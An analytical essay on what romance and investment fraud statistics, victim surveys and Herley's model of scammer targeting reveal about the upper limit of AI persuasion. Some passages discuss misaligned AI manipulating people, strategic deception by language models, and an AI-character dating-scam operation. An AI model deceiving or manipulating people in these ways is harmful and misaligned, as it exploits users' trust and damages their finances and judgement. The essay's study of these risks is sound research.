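# What the success of fraud shows about the ceiling on AI persuasion

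## The argument from fraud and the meanings of a ceiling

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do this in ordinary conversation. Researchers disagree about how persuasive they could become, and much of the disagreement is about a ceiling, which is the largest effect that any persuader, however capable, could have on a given set of people with a given request, channel and length of contact. An AI far more intelligent than any human might talk people into almost anything if the ceiling is high, but would persuade them only a little better than a good salesman does if it is low.

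Fraud looks like evidence that the ceiling is high. In January 2025 a swindler calling himself Donnie wrote to Jean Booth, a 43-year-old American, on the dating site Match. Booth had recently divorced and just lost her job. The two never met or spoke on the phone, but over 237 days and 10,449 messages Booth sent Donnie more than $90,000, including her rent money, and lost her home (Linderman 2026, *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’*).

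A stranger with stolen photographs took everything one woman had, but professional political campaigns look like evidence that the ceiling is low. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) gives zero as the best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

### From swindlers to superhuman persuasion

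The argument from fraud to very persuasive AI has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Human swindlers of ordinary skill get extreme compliance from some people.
2. AI will match the skill of these swindlers and then exceed it.
3. So AI could get extreme compliance from most people, or from any person it chose.

The claim about human swindlers is hard to dispute. Donnie was not an especially skilled swindler. Booth found his photographs on a stranger's Facebook page, he backed out of a video call with an excuse about bandwidth, and he gave a different birthday to another woman he was deceiving less than an hour's drive away. Linderman records that he relied on daily attention, repeated emergencies that needed money, and reproaches whenever Booth doubted him.

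The claim about AI has good support, at least for text conversation, the only channel Donnie used. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that language models beat champion debaters at changing political opinions and professional fundraisers at raising donations. In a week-long experiment closer to fraud, reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants complied with a language model's requests more often than with human operators' requests.

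Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that, for a given request, each person has a threshold, which is the level of skill a persuader needs before that person gives in. Let *F*(*s*) be the share of people whose threshold is no higher than skill *s*. Fraud shows that *F* is above zero at the swindlers' level of skill. If AI is more skilled than the swindlers, *F* is at least as large at the AI's level, because a more skilled persuader can still persuade everyone a less skilled one can. But the conclusion is true only if *F* is close to 1 at the AI's level, and neither premise gives any reason to think it is.

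Today's swindlers would leave the same record of victims in two imaginary populations. In both, two people in a hundred have thresholds low enough for the swindlers to catch them. In the first, the remaining thresholds are spread evenly above the swindlers' level, so every gain in skill catches more people. In the second, the other ninety-eight would never send their savings to someone they hadn't met, whatever he wrote. A superhuman persuader would catch everyone in the first population but no one new in the second.

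The argument therefore also needs the premise that people who don't fall for fraud today are safe mostly because swindlers lack skill. But they may be safe for many other reasons. Some never answer the message. Others are happily married, have no money to send, or have a strict rule against wiring money to strangers. A better persuader could overcome some of these obstacles but perhaps not others.

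Later in Booth's story, after Donnie, another man wrote to her. When she accused him of being a scammer, he admitted it, and they kept talking. Friends warned her again, but when he asked for money to buy shoes for a market stall, she sent $400. One case can't settle much, but this one fits the idea that the target's situation matters a great deal and the persuader's skill matters less than the argument assumes.

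Someone who believes in a high ceiling could fairly reply that if thresholds rise and fall with circumstances, most people may have a bad year at some point, and an AI that stays in contact for a decade could wait for it. That may well be right. If so, the ceiling depends heavily on length of contact, and a result from a ten-minute conversation is weak evidence of how high it is.

### Four readings of "ceiling"

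So far "the ceiling" has covered several different quantities. At least four are in play:

- the largest effect on the most susceptible person;
- the average effect over a whole population;
- the share of people whom a persuader could move to some costly act;
- the chance of moving one named person who is on guard.

The different meanings of a ceiling can give very different results. Suppose a persuader takes the life savings of one person in a thousand and has no effect on anyone else. The most susceptible person has lost everything. The share of people persuaded is 0.1 percent, and the average effect on the chance of handing over one's savings is a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small for almost any experiment to detect. The chance of success with one particular suspicious banker might be zero.

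Fraud is direct evidence about the largest effect persuasion can have on the most susceptible person. Human swindlers have persuaded some people to give up everything they own, which leaves no more money to take. The ceiling for such people, given months of contact, is therefore at least that high.

Fraud provides weaker evidence about the share of people who can be persuaded. According to a poll in the Associated Press' *What to know about the AP/FRONTLINE investigation into scam victims* (2026), 98 percent of Americans suspect that scammers have sent them messages, and three in ten say they have lost money or information to a scam. The second figure counts any loss, however small, and covers years of attempts by many different swindlers, so it is compatible with scams that nearly always fail. For example, if each person receives a thousand scam messages and each message has the same independent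 chance of working, a chance of about 1 in 2,800 per message is enough to catch three people in ten.

Records of victims can't give an average effect over a population, since they leave out everyone who ignored the message.

The most interesting case is the person on guard, and Booth seems to have been one. Her friends and sisters told her that Donnie was a scammer. She asked a friend to run a background check, paid for image searches, confronted Donnie with the results, joined a support group for victims and reported him to the police. "Part of me knew the whole time," she wrote to him in February, before she had sent a dollar. She still sent him money for months, which suggests that suspicion alone is poor protection. But her guard went up late. Three weeks after the first message, and before any request for money, she had a tattoo done in his honour. Stories like hers don't show how an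 official would fare if he knew from the first word that an AI might be trying to manipulate him.

The evidence from campaigns is similarly limited, because an average effect of zero describes what existing campaigns achieve, and a better persuader might achieve more. Any success shows that the ceiling is at least that high, but a failure should lower our estimate of the ceiling only if there is reason to think that nobody could have done better.

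Some apparent disagreements about AI persuasion come partly from different meanings of "ceiling." *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a system could reliably convince most humans of any viewpoint in one conversation. That ceiling concerns the share of people who can be persuaded. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) forecasts that AI will have difficulty durably changing public opinion at scale, which is closer to a claim about the average effect. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* falls in between. It argues that an AI that has earned trust through good advice could get most people to do something slightly crazy, though not to believe that 1+1=3. That essay and the forecast about public opinion could both be right.

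Superhuman persuasion means persuading better than the best humans do when they make the same request of the same people through the same channel. A system could do that and still fail to persuade most people.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Fraud and campaigning also differ in their means. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, sort the means into nested categories. The broadest is influence, which includes coercion. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's thinking and choosing, in a way the person could in principle resist. It includes rational persuasion, which uses open argument and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs.

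Authors dispute whether deception requires intent. Jones and Bergen leave intent out of their basic definition because it is unclear whether language models have intentions. In ordinary use, though, deception means causing a false belief on purpose, as a swindler does when he invents a daughter with school fees. For AI, a workable substitute is what Jones and Bergen call strategic deception, in which a system can give true answers but selectively gives false ones when its instructions or rewards favour them.

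This matters for the ceiling because a lie can account for most of a fraud's persuasive effect. If Donnie had been a soldier stranded abroad who loved Booth and meant to live with her, sending him money might have been generous and even sensible. "This is just what partners do," she told him. On that view, the swindler could rely on Booth's loyalty as long as she believed his story, so he never had to change what she valued. A campaign worker asking someone to vote for a candidate they dislike faces a different task, and usually has to attempt it without making up facts about the candidate.

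### How studies measure persuasion

To find out what a persuader causes, researchers need to know what people would have done without the attempt to persuade them. They randomly assign some people to a treated group, which receives the attempt, and others to a control group, which gets nothing or a conversation about something neutral. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the attempt. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) uses the standard measure, the average effect, which is the mean opinion in the treated group minus the mean opinion in the control group.

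Chance alone produces some difference between any two groups, so researchers also report a confidence interval. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 percent of its 95 percent intervals would contain the true effect. In the debating experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did on a 0 to 100 scale, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1. Chance is a poor explanation for that difference because the whole interval is well above zero. When the debaters returned after coaching, they did 1.0 point better than before, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. That interval includes zero, so the coaching may have helped a little or not at all.

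The same average effect can result from a large effect on a few people or a tiny effect on everyone. If a fraction *p* of people are susceptible and move by an amount *d*, and nobody else moves, the average effect is *p* × *d*. This variation in how far the same attempt moves different people is called heterogeneity. The effect among the selected is the effect on people whom some process has already filtered, such as those who answered a scammer's first message, and it can be many times the average. Campaigns can exploit this difference too. Kalla and Broockman, summarising their research, describe an organisation that ran early experiments to find persuadable voters and then concentrated on them. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition.

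The setting matters as much as the sample. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, usually for pay, and question them after they read a message or hold a conversation. In a field experiment, the attempt reaches people in ordinary life, where they can close the door or delete the text. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments largely ensure the first step by paying people to take part. If a conversation moves those who have it by 10 points, but only one person in twenty would have it unpaid, the average effect in the field is half a point. A romance swindler also relies on unpaid attention, but he works with the people who give it. Booth was soon arranging her days around Donnie's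 messages.

### Points, switches and payments

Even well-run experiments may report similar numbers that mean different things. In an invented town, 100 people rate a proposed bridge from 0 to 100, and any rating above 50 counts as support. Sixty people rate it 30, ten rate it 48 and thirty rate it 90. Without persuasion, none of them would change their rating or give money. Three persuaders try separately, each starting from these same ratings. Ann raises the sixty firm opponents from 30 to 40. Ben raises the ten waverers from 48 to 52. Cara changes no ratings but gets fifteen of the thirty supporters to pay £20 each into the bridge fund.

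| Persuader | Average shift on the scale | Opponents who switch sides | People who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 points | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 0.4 points | 14% | 0% |
| Cara | 0 points | 0% | 15% |

If each persuader's study reported only its best figure, the reported figures would be 6, 14 and 15, and Ann would look the weakest even though she changed opinion far more than the others did. There is no fixed way to convert one column into another, because the conversion depends on where people started and on what the request required of them.

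Real studies mix these units too, sometimes within one paper. Hackenburg and colleagues report points on an agreement scale, but also that 48 percent of initial opponents ended up in support after talking to AI, against 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. In their donation result, AI had an advantage of 14.7 percentage points over the fundraisers, which is just under 15 pence more per person out of a £1 bonus. The 46 percent in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* measures compliance, not a change of opinion. It is the share of people who did what they were asked to do, and the figure for the human operators was 18 percent.

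Research also supports the split between Ann and Cara. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. They found practically no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination raised support for a petition and how much it raised the number of people who signed. The changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Signing took only a name, an email address and about a minute, which is much less to ask of someone than sending their rent money to a stranger.

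## Fraud records and victim surveys

Americans who lose money to fraud can report it to two federal agencies. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints about every kind of online crime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, runs a larger database that combines reports from the public, companies and other agencies. That database also includes some of the FBI's complaints, so the two totals overlap and can't be added together to get a national figure.

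The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. Fraud accounts for about 85 percent of the losses. The rest came from crimes such as data breaches, which may not require persuading anyone. Only about 2 percent of complaints mention AI, so the figures mostly reflect fraud by humans, as far as victims could tell. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, gives 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. Both agencies count investment fraud and romance fraud separately, though a case in which a romance swindler talks a victim into a fake investment could fall into either category.

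| 2025 | Complaints to the FBI | Losses, FBI | Mean loss, FBI | Losses, FTC | Median loss, FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 | $7.9 billion | over $10,000 |
| Romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 | $1.48 billion | $2,020 |

The median is the loss of the victim in the middle, with half losing more and half losing less. The FTC's statement actually calls its investment figure an average, and a consumer alert from the FTC (2026) gives the romance figure simply as an amount "per person", but both look like medians. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* reports FTC data for the third quarter of 2025, when about 11,200 people said they had lost $398 million to romance scams. That is around $35,500 each, while the median was $2,218. (The alert also prints the yearly romance total as $1.48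 million, which must be a slip for billion, since the first nine months alone came to more than $1.16 billion.)

When the mean is sixteen times the median, a few victims are losing very large sums and most are losing far less. The FTC's yearly report on older consumers (2025) found that 13 percent of people who reported a loss in 2024 had lost $10,000 or more, and that their losses made up 93 percent of the total. Among people aged 60 and over, 5,125 reported losing more than $100,000. If only one such victim in fifteen makes a report, and half of the reports leave out the victim's age, there would be about 150,000 of these victims a year, or roughly two in every thousand Americans over 60. This estimate is rough, but it would have to be far too low for most people over 60 to be losing this much each year.

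When fraud succeeds, its effect on the victim is about as large as it could be. In some of the costliest impostor scams, a fake bank alert persuades people to move their money to "protect" it. The FTC (2026) describes the resulting losses as "often limited only by their available funds".

### Victims who never complain

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used several FTC surveys and found that only 4.8 percent of victims had complained to a government body or to a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. A second study, which the FTC also cites, searched the agency's complaint database for the names of customers from nine FTC court cases against fraudulent companies. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0 percent of the victims had complained, compared with 6.7 percent in cases where it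 was higher.

The FTC uses these last two rates to estimate that Americans lost $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024, including unreported losses. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the reporting rate for losses of that size is unknown, and they make up nearly all the reported money. If everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it, the estimate falls to $31.3 billion, about a sixth as much.

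Under-reporting distorts estimates of the typical loss as well as the total. If people complain more readily after a big loss, as the rise from 2.0 to 6.7 percent suggests, then complaint records make fraud look rarer than it is but more damaging to each victim. Reported losses also depend on where victims complain. Fraud.org's *New Report* on the top ten scams of 2025 gives median losses of $30,000 for investment scams and $15,000 for "friendship and sweetheart" scams, several times the FTC's figures for much the same crimes.

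Complaint records leave out victims who don't yet know that they are being defrauded. In Operation Level Up, FBI agents look for people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud and warn them. They reached 3,780 people in 2025, and 78 percent of them didn't know that it was a scam.

### Ever, in a year and per approach

Surveys of random samples avoid some of these problems because they include people who would never have filed a complaint. *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud in the United States* (Anderson 2019) reports a survey in which Gallup telephoned 3,717 adults in 2017 and asked about 19 specific frauds and two more general kinds. It found that 15.9 percent had been victims of at least one in the previous year, which corresponds to 40 million U.S. adults.

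The definitions are broad, so this figure may make it seem easier to persuade people to part with money than it is. The most common fraud on the list, weight-loss products that don't work, affected 2.6 percent of adults. Anderson counted anyone who used a product that promised easy weight loss and then lost less than half the weight they had expected to lose. The list also includes unauthorised bills, which may take no persuasion at all. The median loss in the survey was $100, but the survey left out investment fraud, where the largest losses are.

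A narrower survey of the same year, summarised in Police and Security News' *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, found that 1.25 percent of adults, or three million people, had been victims of personal financial fraud in the previous twelve months. That is less than a twelfth of Anderson's figure, and half of what he found for weight-loss products alone. Burnes and colleagues pooled a dozen studies of older Americans in a 2017 meta-analysis and put the yearly share at a little over 5 percent. Estimates of the yearly share of Americans who fall for fraud therefore range from about one in a hundred to one in six, depending mostly on what the researcher counts as fraud.

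These figures don't measure the share of people who have ever lost something to a scam, which was three in ten in the Associated Press poll, or the share who yield to a given approach, which comes closest to measuring persuasive skill. Complaint data suggest that this second share is low. Quartz (2026) reports that about four in five people who complained to the FTC of an impostor scam in 2025 had lost nothing. In Australia, 200,675 people reported scams that year and 28,202 of them, or 14 percent, reported losing money, according to the government's National Anti-Scam Centre. Hardly anyone reports every scam message they delete, so scams must fail much more often than these numbers suggest.

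*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu and colleagues, 2023) measured a success rate per approach by running a mock scam. The researchers contacted older adults living in the community in the name of an invented government agency, about a possible breach of their retirement benefit accounts. Of those approached, 68.5 percent didn't engage. Another 15.1 percent engaged but seemed wary, and neither confirmed nor shared any personal information. The other 16.4 percent engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of them gave personal information, which is about 12 percent of everyone approached. The result can easily be read as a causal effect even without a control group, because nobody gives their details to an invented agency that hasn't contacted them.

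One person in eight is a high yield for an agency that researchers made up, but the request was small. No one had to send money, and some of those who gave personal details might have refused to empty an account. The figure also depends heavily on who is counted. Among the 31.5 percent who engaged at all, nearly four in ten gave information, so a swindler who counted only the people who answered would overestimate his persuasiveness about threefold.

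How much better a more skilled persuader could have done depends on the 68.5 percent. Some of them presumably never took in the message, so a better script would have made no difference. Others may have read or heard it and suspected fraud, and skill might matter a lot with them. The study gives a floor of about 12 percent for this population and this request, but it doesn't establish a ceiling.

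Fraud records and victim surveys are still better evidence than most experiments could provide, because they measure what people did. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, for example, showed participants a scam letter and asked whether they intended to respond. What people say they intend in a study may differ from what they do when a letter arrives at home.

### What the victim believes in a long fraud

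People who run long frauds want much more than a few personal details. The costliest kind in 2025 was cryptocurrency investment fraud, at $7.2 billion.

The swindler makes contact by text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, and soon moves the conversation to a messaging service. At this point the victim need only believe that she has met someone friendly, and he may not have asked her for anything. Often he then introduces her to a group of supposed insiders who give trading advice. Romance swindlers can take longer to bring up investing. According to the FTC's alert, they build a relationship over time, then one day start talking about money and offer to help invest it. By now the victim thinks that someone who understands investing, and who perhaps loves her, is sharing a good opportunity with her.

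The victim sends some cryptocurrency to what looks like a trading platform. The platform is fake, but it displays profits, which probably persuade her more than any argument could, because she now seems to have evidence of her own. To her, a second, larger deposit means adding to an investment that has already done well. The swindlers may even offer her a loan for it. In 2025 FBI agents stopped one victim from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings and another from selling her house to invest $500,000.

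When the victim tries to withdraw her money, the swindlers tell her she must first pay taxes and fees. If she still believes she has a balance of several hundred thousand dollars, paying a few thousand to release it is reasonable. The swindlers then disappear with everything. Some victims later hear from another scammer who offers to recover the lost money.

This victim makes a series of decisions, most of which would be sensible if the story were true. No one ever asks her to give her life savings to a stranger. As with Jean Booth, the swindler has to change what she believes but not what she wants. Fraud is therefore good evidence that people will act on a well-supported lie and do themselves great harm, but weaker evidence that a persuader could get people to do something that would look bad to them even if they believed everything the persuader told them.

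If the false belief accounts for much of fraud's success, correcting it should free many victims, and there is some sign that it does. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved the people it reached in 2025 about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each. But the agency is judging its own work, and Booth's case shows that a warning can fail.

Swindlers also try to prevent anyone from correcting the victim's false belief in time. FTC staff telephone older people who have lost money to callers posing as the FTC. Many say they complied because they thought the caller worked for a federal agency or the police, and that his threats of legal action made them act before they could think or consult their families. Staff sometimes struggle to convince these victims that they really work for the FTC. A persuader gains a great deal when his target hears from no one else, and someone with a talkative family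 or a cautious bank is harder to defraud, largely regardless of her own judgement.

### Susceptible people and susceptible moments

Popular explanations of fraud include the victim's loneliness, recent bereavement or overconfidence in their own judgement. These are plausible, but complaint statistics are a poor way to check them, because the agencies publish victims' ages, losses and payment methods but have no figures on how many friends victims had.

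Fraud records and victim surveys provide more information about age than about any other trait. Contrary to what people expect, the FTC found that adults over 60 reported losing money to fraud at a lower rate than younger adults in 2024. When they did lose money, they lost more, with a median of $900, rising to $1,650 for people over 80. Anderson found no significant link between age and complaining, so differences in who files reports probably don't fully explain this pattern. (The same can't be assumed for education, because better-educated victims complained more.) The age difference also depends heavily on the kind of fraud. Older people were five times as likely as younger ones to report a loss to a fake computer technician, but less likely to report one to a fake employer, shop or investment. People seem to be susceptible to particular requests, and a single scale of gullibility would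 fit these figures badly.

Yu and colleagues had better data on individuals, and found that cognition, financial literacy and awareness of scams were all associated with how people responded to the mock agency. These factors differ in how long they last. Cognitive decline usually gets worse, whereas a leaflet or a conversation with a daughter can quickly raise someone's awareness of scams. Anderson links a similar mix of stable traits and circumstances to higher rates of victimisation in the 2017 survey. A general willingness to take risks is fairly stable, but a serious negative life event in the previous two years is a circumstance, as Booth's divorce and lost job were. Discomfort with one's debts could be either, and could also result from the fraud.

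Serious fraud is rare, so even a trait strongly linked to falling for it is a weak predictor of who will. At the rate of the third quarter, about 45,000 Americans a year report losing money to a romance scam. If only 2 percent of victims report, the true number is a little over two million, or just under 1 percent of adults. If loneliness tripled that risk, about 3 percent of lonely people would lose money this way in a given year. The FINRA Foundation's *Findings from a Pilot Study to Measure Financial Fraud* (2017) concluded that no demographic or socioeconomic group is immune, which is consistent with risk that is uneven but widespread.

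A survey covering one year would not show whether susceptibility to fraud belongs to certain people or to certain moments in anyone's life. Imagine two countries in which fraud catches 1.25 percent of adults every year. In the first, it catches the same gullible people each time. In the second, everyone runs an equal risk, because anyone can have a bad month. After thirty years, 1.25 percent of adults in the first country would have fallen for a fraud at some point, compared with 31 percent in the second.

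The three in ten from the Associated Press poll looks a lot like the figure for the second country, but the calculation is very sensitive to how fraud is defined. If everyone faced the same risk each year, Anderson's yearly rate of 15.9 percent would produce three in ten victims within about two years and virtually the whole population within thirty. The poll would then suggest that the same people are defrauded repeatedly, or that people who bought a useless diet pill don't remember it as a scam. Settling the matter would require more than comparing different surveys, such as a study that followed the same people for decades with one definition of fraud.

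There is clearer evidence that frauds cluster within a year. Anderson estimated 61.8 million incidents in twelve months. If these had fallen at random on American adults, about 55 million people would have suffered at least one, but only 40 million did, so the incidents were concentrated among fewer people than chance would predict. In the narrower survey, about 5 percent of victims had suffered two or more types of fraud, several times what chance would produce. Both findings could reflect either lasting gullibility or temporary circumstances that made some people more vulnerable that year.

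A persuader gains more by staying in contact and waiting for a target's bad year if the risk moves between people than if the same people are always at risk. Roughly two in a thousand older Americans lose more than $100,000 to fraud each year. Over twenty years, the share who lose that much would still be about two in a thousand if the same people were at risk throughout, but about 4 percent if the risk fell evenly on everyone. Both figures are far below a majority, but they reflect swindlers who mostly don't stay in contact with their victims for long.

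The truth is probably a mixture, since some vulnerabilities, such as dementia, are lasting and others, such as those caused by a divorce, are temporary. Some of the clustering may have nothing to do with the victims' characters or circumstances. Swindlers who offer to recover lost money look for people who have already paid a swindler, so part of what looks like weakness in the victim is the swindler's choice of target.

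## How swindlers select victims and why averages hide them

Sending a scam message takes almost no effort, but talking a stranger out of his savings can take weeks, so a swindler needs to tell early on who is likely to pay. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley modelled this problem in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) and concluded that a swindler can earn more by opening with a story that hardly anyone believes.

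### When it pays to pursue everyone

Herley imagines a population of *N* people. Some are viable, meaning that a swindler who pursues them always gets their money. The density of viable people, *d*, is their share of the population. The swindler makes a net gain of *G* from each viable person he pursues and loses *C* on each non-viable person he pursues.

The swindler can't see who is viable, although he may have clues, such as where someone lives or works. Two rates describe how well he uses them. The true positive rate, *tp*, is the share of viable people he pursues, and the false positive rate, *fp*, is the share of everyone else he pursues. His expected profit is then

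profit = *N* × [*d* × *tp* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *fp* × *C*]

Suppose he ignores the clues and pursues everyone. Both rates are then 1, and he makes money only if *d* × *G* is larger than (1 − *d*) × *C*. Rearranging this gives

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If a swindler gains $2,000 from each viable person and loses $20 on each wasted conversation, trying the fraud on everyone is profitable only if more than 20/2,020, or about 1 percent, of people are viable. A fraud that works on one person in fifty is therefore worth trying on everyone, but with one that works on one in a thousand, the swindler would spend about $20,000 on the other 999 people for every $2,000 gained.

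Whether someone is a viable victim depends on the fraud as well as the person. Herley points out that being rich doesn't make someone viable, and he counts an attack as a failure if the thief gets someone's banking passwords but can't permanently move the money out.

### Why an absurd opening can raise profit

When viable victims are too rare for a swindler to pursue everyone, he has to be choosy. In an email fraud his effort begins when someone replies, so he selects mainly through the wording of his first message. Herley found that 51 percent of the scam emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34 percent named some other West African country. By 2011 Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria", so a swindler who wanted as many replies as possible would have named almost anywhere else.

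But he may not want as many replies as possible. Say he writes to a million people, 100 of them viable. The reply counts below are invented, and each viable person who replies is again worth $2,000.

| Opening message | Replies from viable people | Other replies | Profit at $20 per wasted conversation | Profit at $0.20 per wasted conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 80 | 10,000 | −$40,000 | $158,000 |
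| Absurd | 40 | 500 | $70,000 | $79,900 |

If each wasted conversation costs $20, the absurd message turns the swindler's loss into a profit. He reaches half as many victims but avoids 9,500 people who would have wasted his time. The 1 percent threshold still applies, but to the people who reply. Viable people make up 0.8 percent of those who answer the plausible message and 7.4 percent of those who answer the absurd one.

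Herley also works out how choosy the swindler should be. As he relaxes his standards he pursues more viable people and more of everyone else, and he should stop when the next few prospects would cost as much as they bring in. That happens where

(rise in *tp*) / (rise in *fp*) = [(1 − *d*) / *d*] × (*C* / *G*)

As viable people become rarer, the right-hand side grows and the swindler has to be more selective. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the clues are good enough to rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90 percent of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the swindler does best by pursuing 82 percent of the viable people. If only one in a hundred is viable, the best share falls to 34 percent. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

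This explanation is neat, but Herley infers it from the emails' wording and doesn't compare how much different openings earn. Swindlers may just copy messages that have worked for others. That would still fit the model, since Herley expects swindlers to find the best strategy mostly by trial and error.

His description of the people who reply as "the most gullible" is more doubtful. A post on the security blog flyingpenguin, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, cites research on the language of these emails that reported the victims were mainly well-educated westerners, including professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. They can't be treated as a representative sample. But the model can hold even if victims aren't gullible in general. A banker could be a viable target for one story about a stranded fortune and for no other fraud.

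Some frauds begin with a plausible message rather than an absurd one. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of scam text messages, notes that scammers may prefer American or local phone numbers because they look more trustworthy and people are less likely to ignore them. A swindler who opens plausibly gets more replies from people who will never pay, and has to weed them out later.

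### Screening inside a scam compound

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes how this weeding works, based on interviews with 145 insiders. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia had trafficked most of them and forced them to run romance and investment frauds. Workers send messages in bulk, then use the first few conversations to find out a target's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team uses the answers to decide whether to pursue the target.

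Swindlers look for people who have money and show signs of susceptibility, such as loneliness, eager replies and little scepticism. They drop people who have limited means, rarely answer, keep raising doubts or don't warm to the worker. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff did this screening and the weeks of scripted chat that followed. When a victim trusted them enough, these workers handed the case to a senior specialist, who took the money.

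The specialist therefore only meets people who have already passed several filters, so his success rate can greatly exaggerate how persuasive he is. To continue the invented example, suppose that the chat workers keep all 40 viable people who answered the absurd message and drop all but 20 of the other 500. The specialist now talks to 60 people and gets money from 40 of them, a success rate of two in three. Yet the same fraud succeeds with only 7.4 percent of the people who reply, and with 0.004 percent of the million who got the email.

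The persuasion still had an enormous effect on the 40 victims. Selection explains only how the swindler found them.

Selection also limits what we can learn from fraud about people who don't fall for it. The compounds drop anyone with persistent doubts because other targets take less work, so their records can't show whether a skilled persuader would have overcome those doubts in six months. Someone who believes the ceiling is high can correctly point out that most people have never faced a swindler who really tried.

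In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar says that many people have felt safe because they were clever enough to see through the Nigerian prince scam, and that this assumption will start to fail as sophisticated cons become cheaper. If Herley is right, scammers make their emails absurd to put such people off, so seeing through one is poor evidence that they could resist a good scam.

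### Cheaper conversation without better persuasion

Language models can hold thousands of conversations at once for very little money. If a wasted conversation costs $0.20 instead of $20, the threshold for pursuing everyone falls from about 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. (*G*, the gain after costs, would also rise by up to $19.80, but this barely changes the threshold.) At $20 per wasted conversation, a fraud that works on one person in a thousand loses money unless the swindler can screen people well, but at $0.20 he can profitably try it on everyone.

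In the last column of the table, conversation costs so little that the swindler no longer needs to frighten off time-wasters, and the plausible message earns about twice as much as the absurd one. He switches to the plausible message once the cost falls below about $8.40. He then has 80 victims instead of 40, although the same 100 people are viable and he is no better at talking to them.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's argument to language models. They argue that the labour of persuading people who reply limits human-run scams, and that language models will remove this limit. They also expect AI to deceive more people, because a subtle and flexible scammer can fool many who would never believe a story about a king's fortune.

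That second claim lumps together two groups of people. Some would have paid if they had got into conversation, but the absurd opening put them off. A swindler can win them back with a plausible opening and no extra skill. Others would have seen through a human swindler later in the conversation but wouldn't see through the AI. Only this second group makes *d* larger and is evidence of better persuasion. The week-long experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, in which people complied with the model more often than with human operators, gives some reason to think such people exist.

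Cheap conversation also makes fraud less risky for the swindler. Herley considers a swindler who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand. If he starts with $10,000, he can make 500 attempts and has about a 60 percent chance of running out of money before he finds his first victim. At $0.20 each, the same budget pays for 50,000 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is negligible. The extra attempts would also teach him what a likely victim looks like, which is hard to learn when victims are rare.

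How far costs have fallen is less clear. Insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a language model. But all 34 interviewees asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Some syndicates were also testing set-ups in which one worker chats with several victims at once.

A more recent case involves much less human labour. According to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, the AI developer Anthropic discovered a China-based operation that had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with over 4,700 AI characters. In two weeks, the characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, or about 94 per person. Conversations with that many people would have cost $500,000 at $20 per person, or $5,000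 at $0.20. The operation had a wide reach, but the number of messages doesn't measure how persuasive they were.

Growth in AI-assisted fraud is therefore weak evidence of a higher ceiling. KSL also mentions FBI data showing that losses to romance fraud rose 38 percent in a year. Cheaper conversation, better persuasion, more swindlers, or victims who are more willing to report could each cause a rise like that. The share of targets who pay would better separate cost from skill. When conversation gets cheaper, swindlers can afford to pursue less promising people, so this share should fall. In the table, it drops from 7.4 to 0.8 percent when the swindler switches to the plausible message. If AI were simply more persuasive with the same kind of people, the share should rise.

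### Everyone vulnerable, hardly anyone attacked

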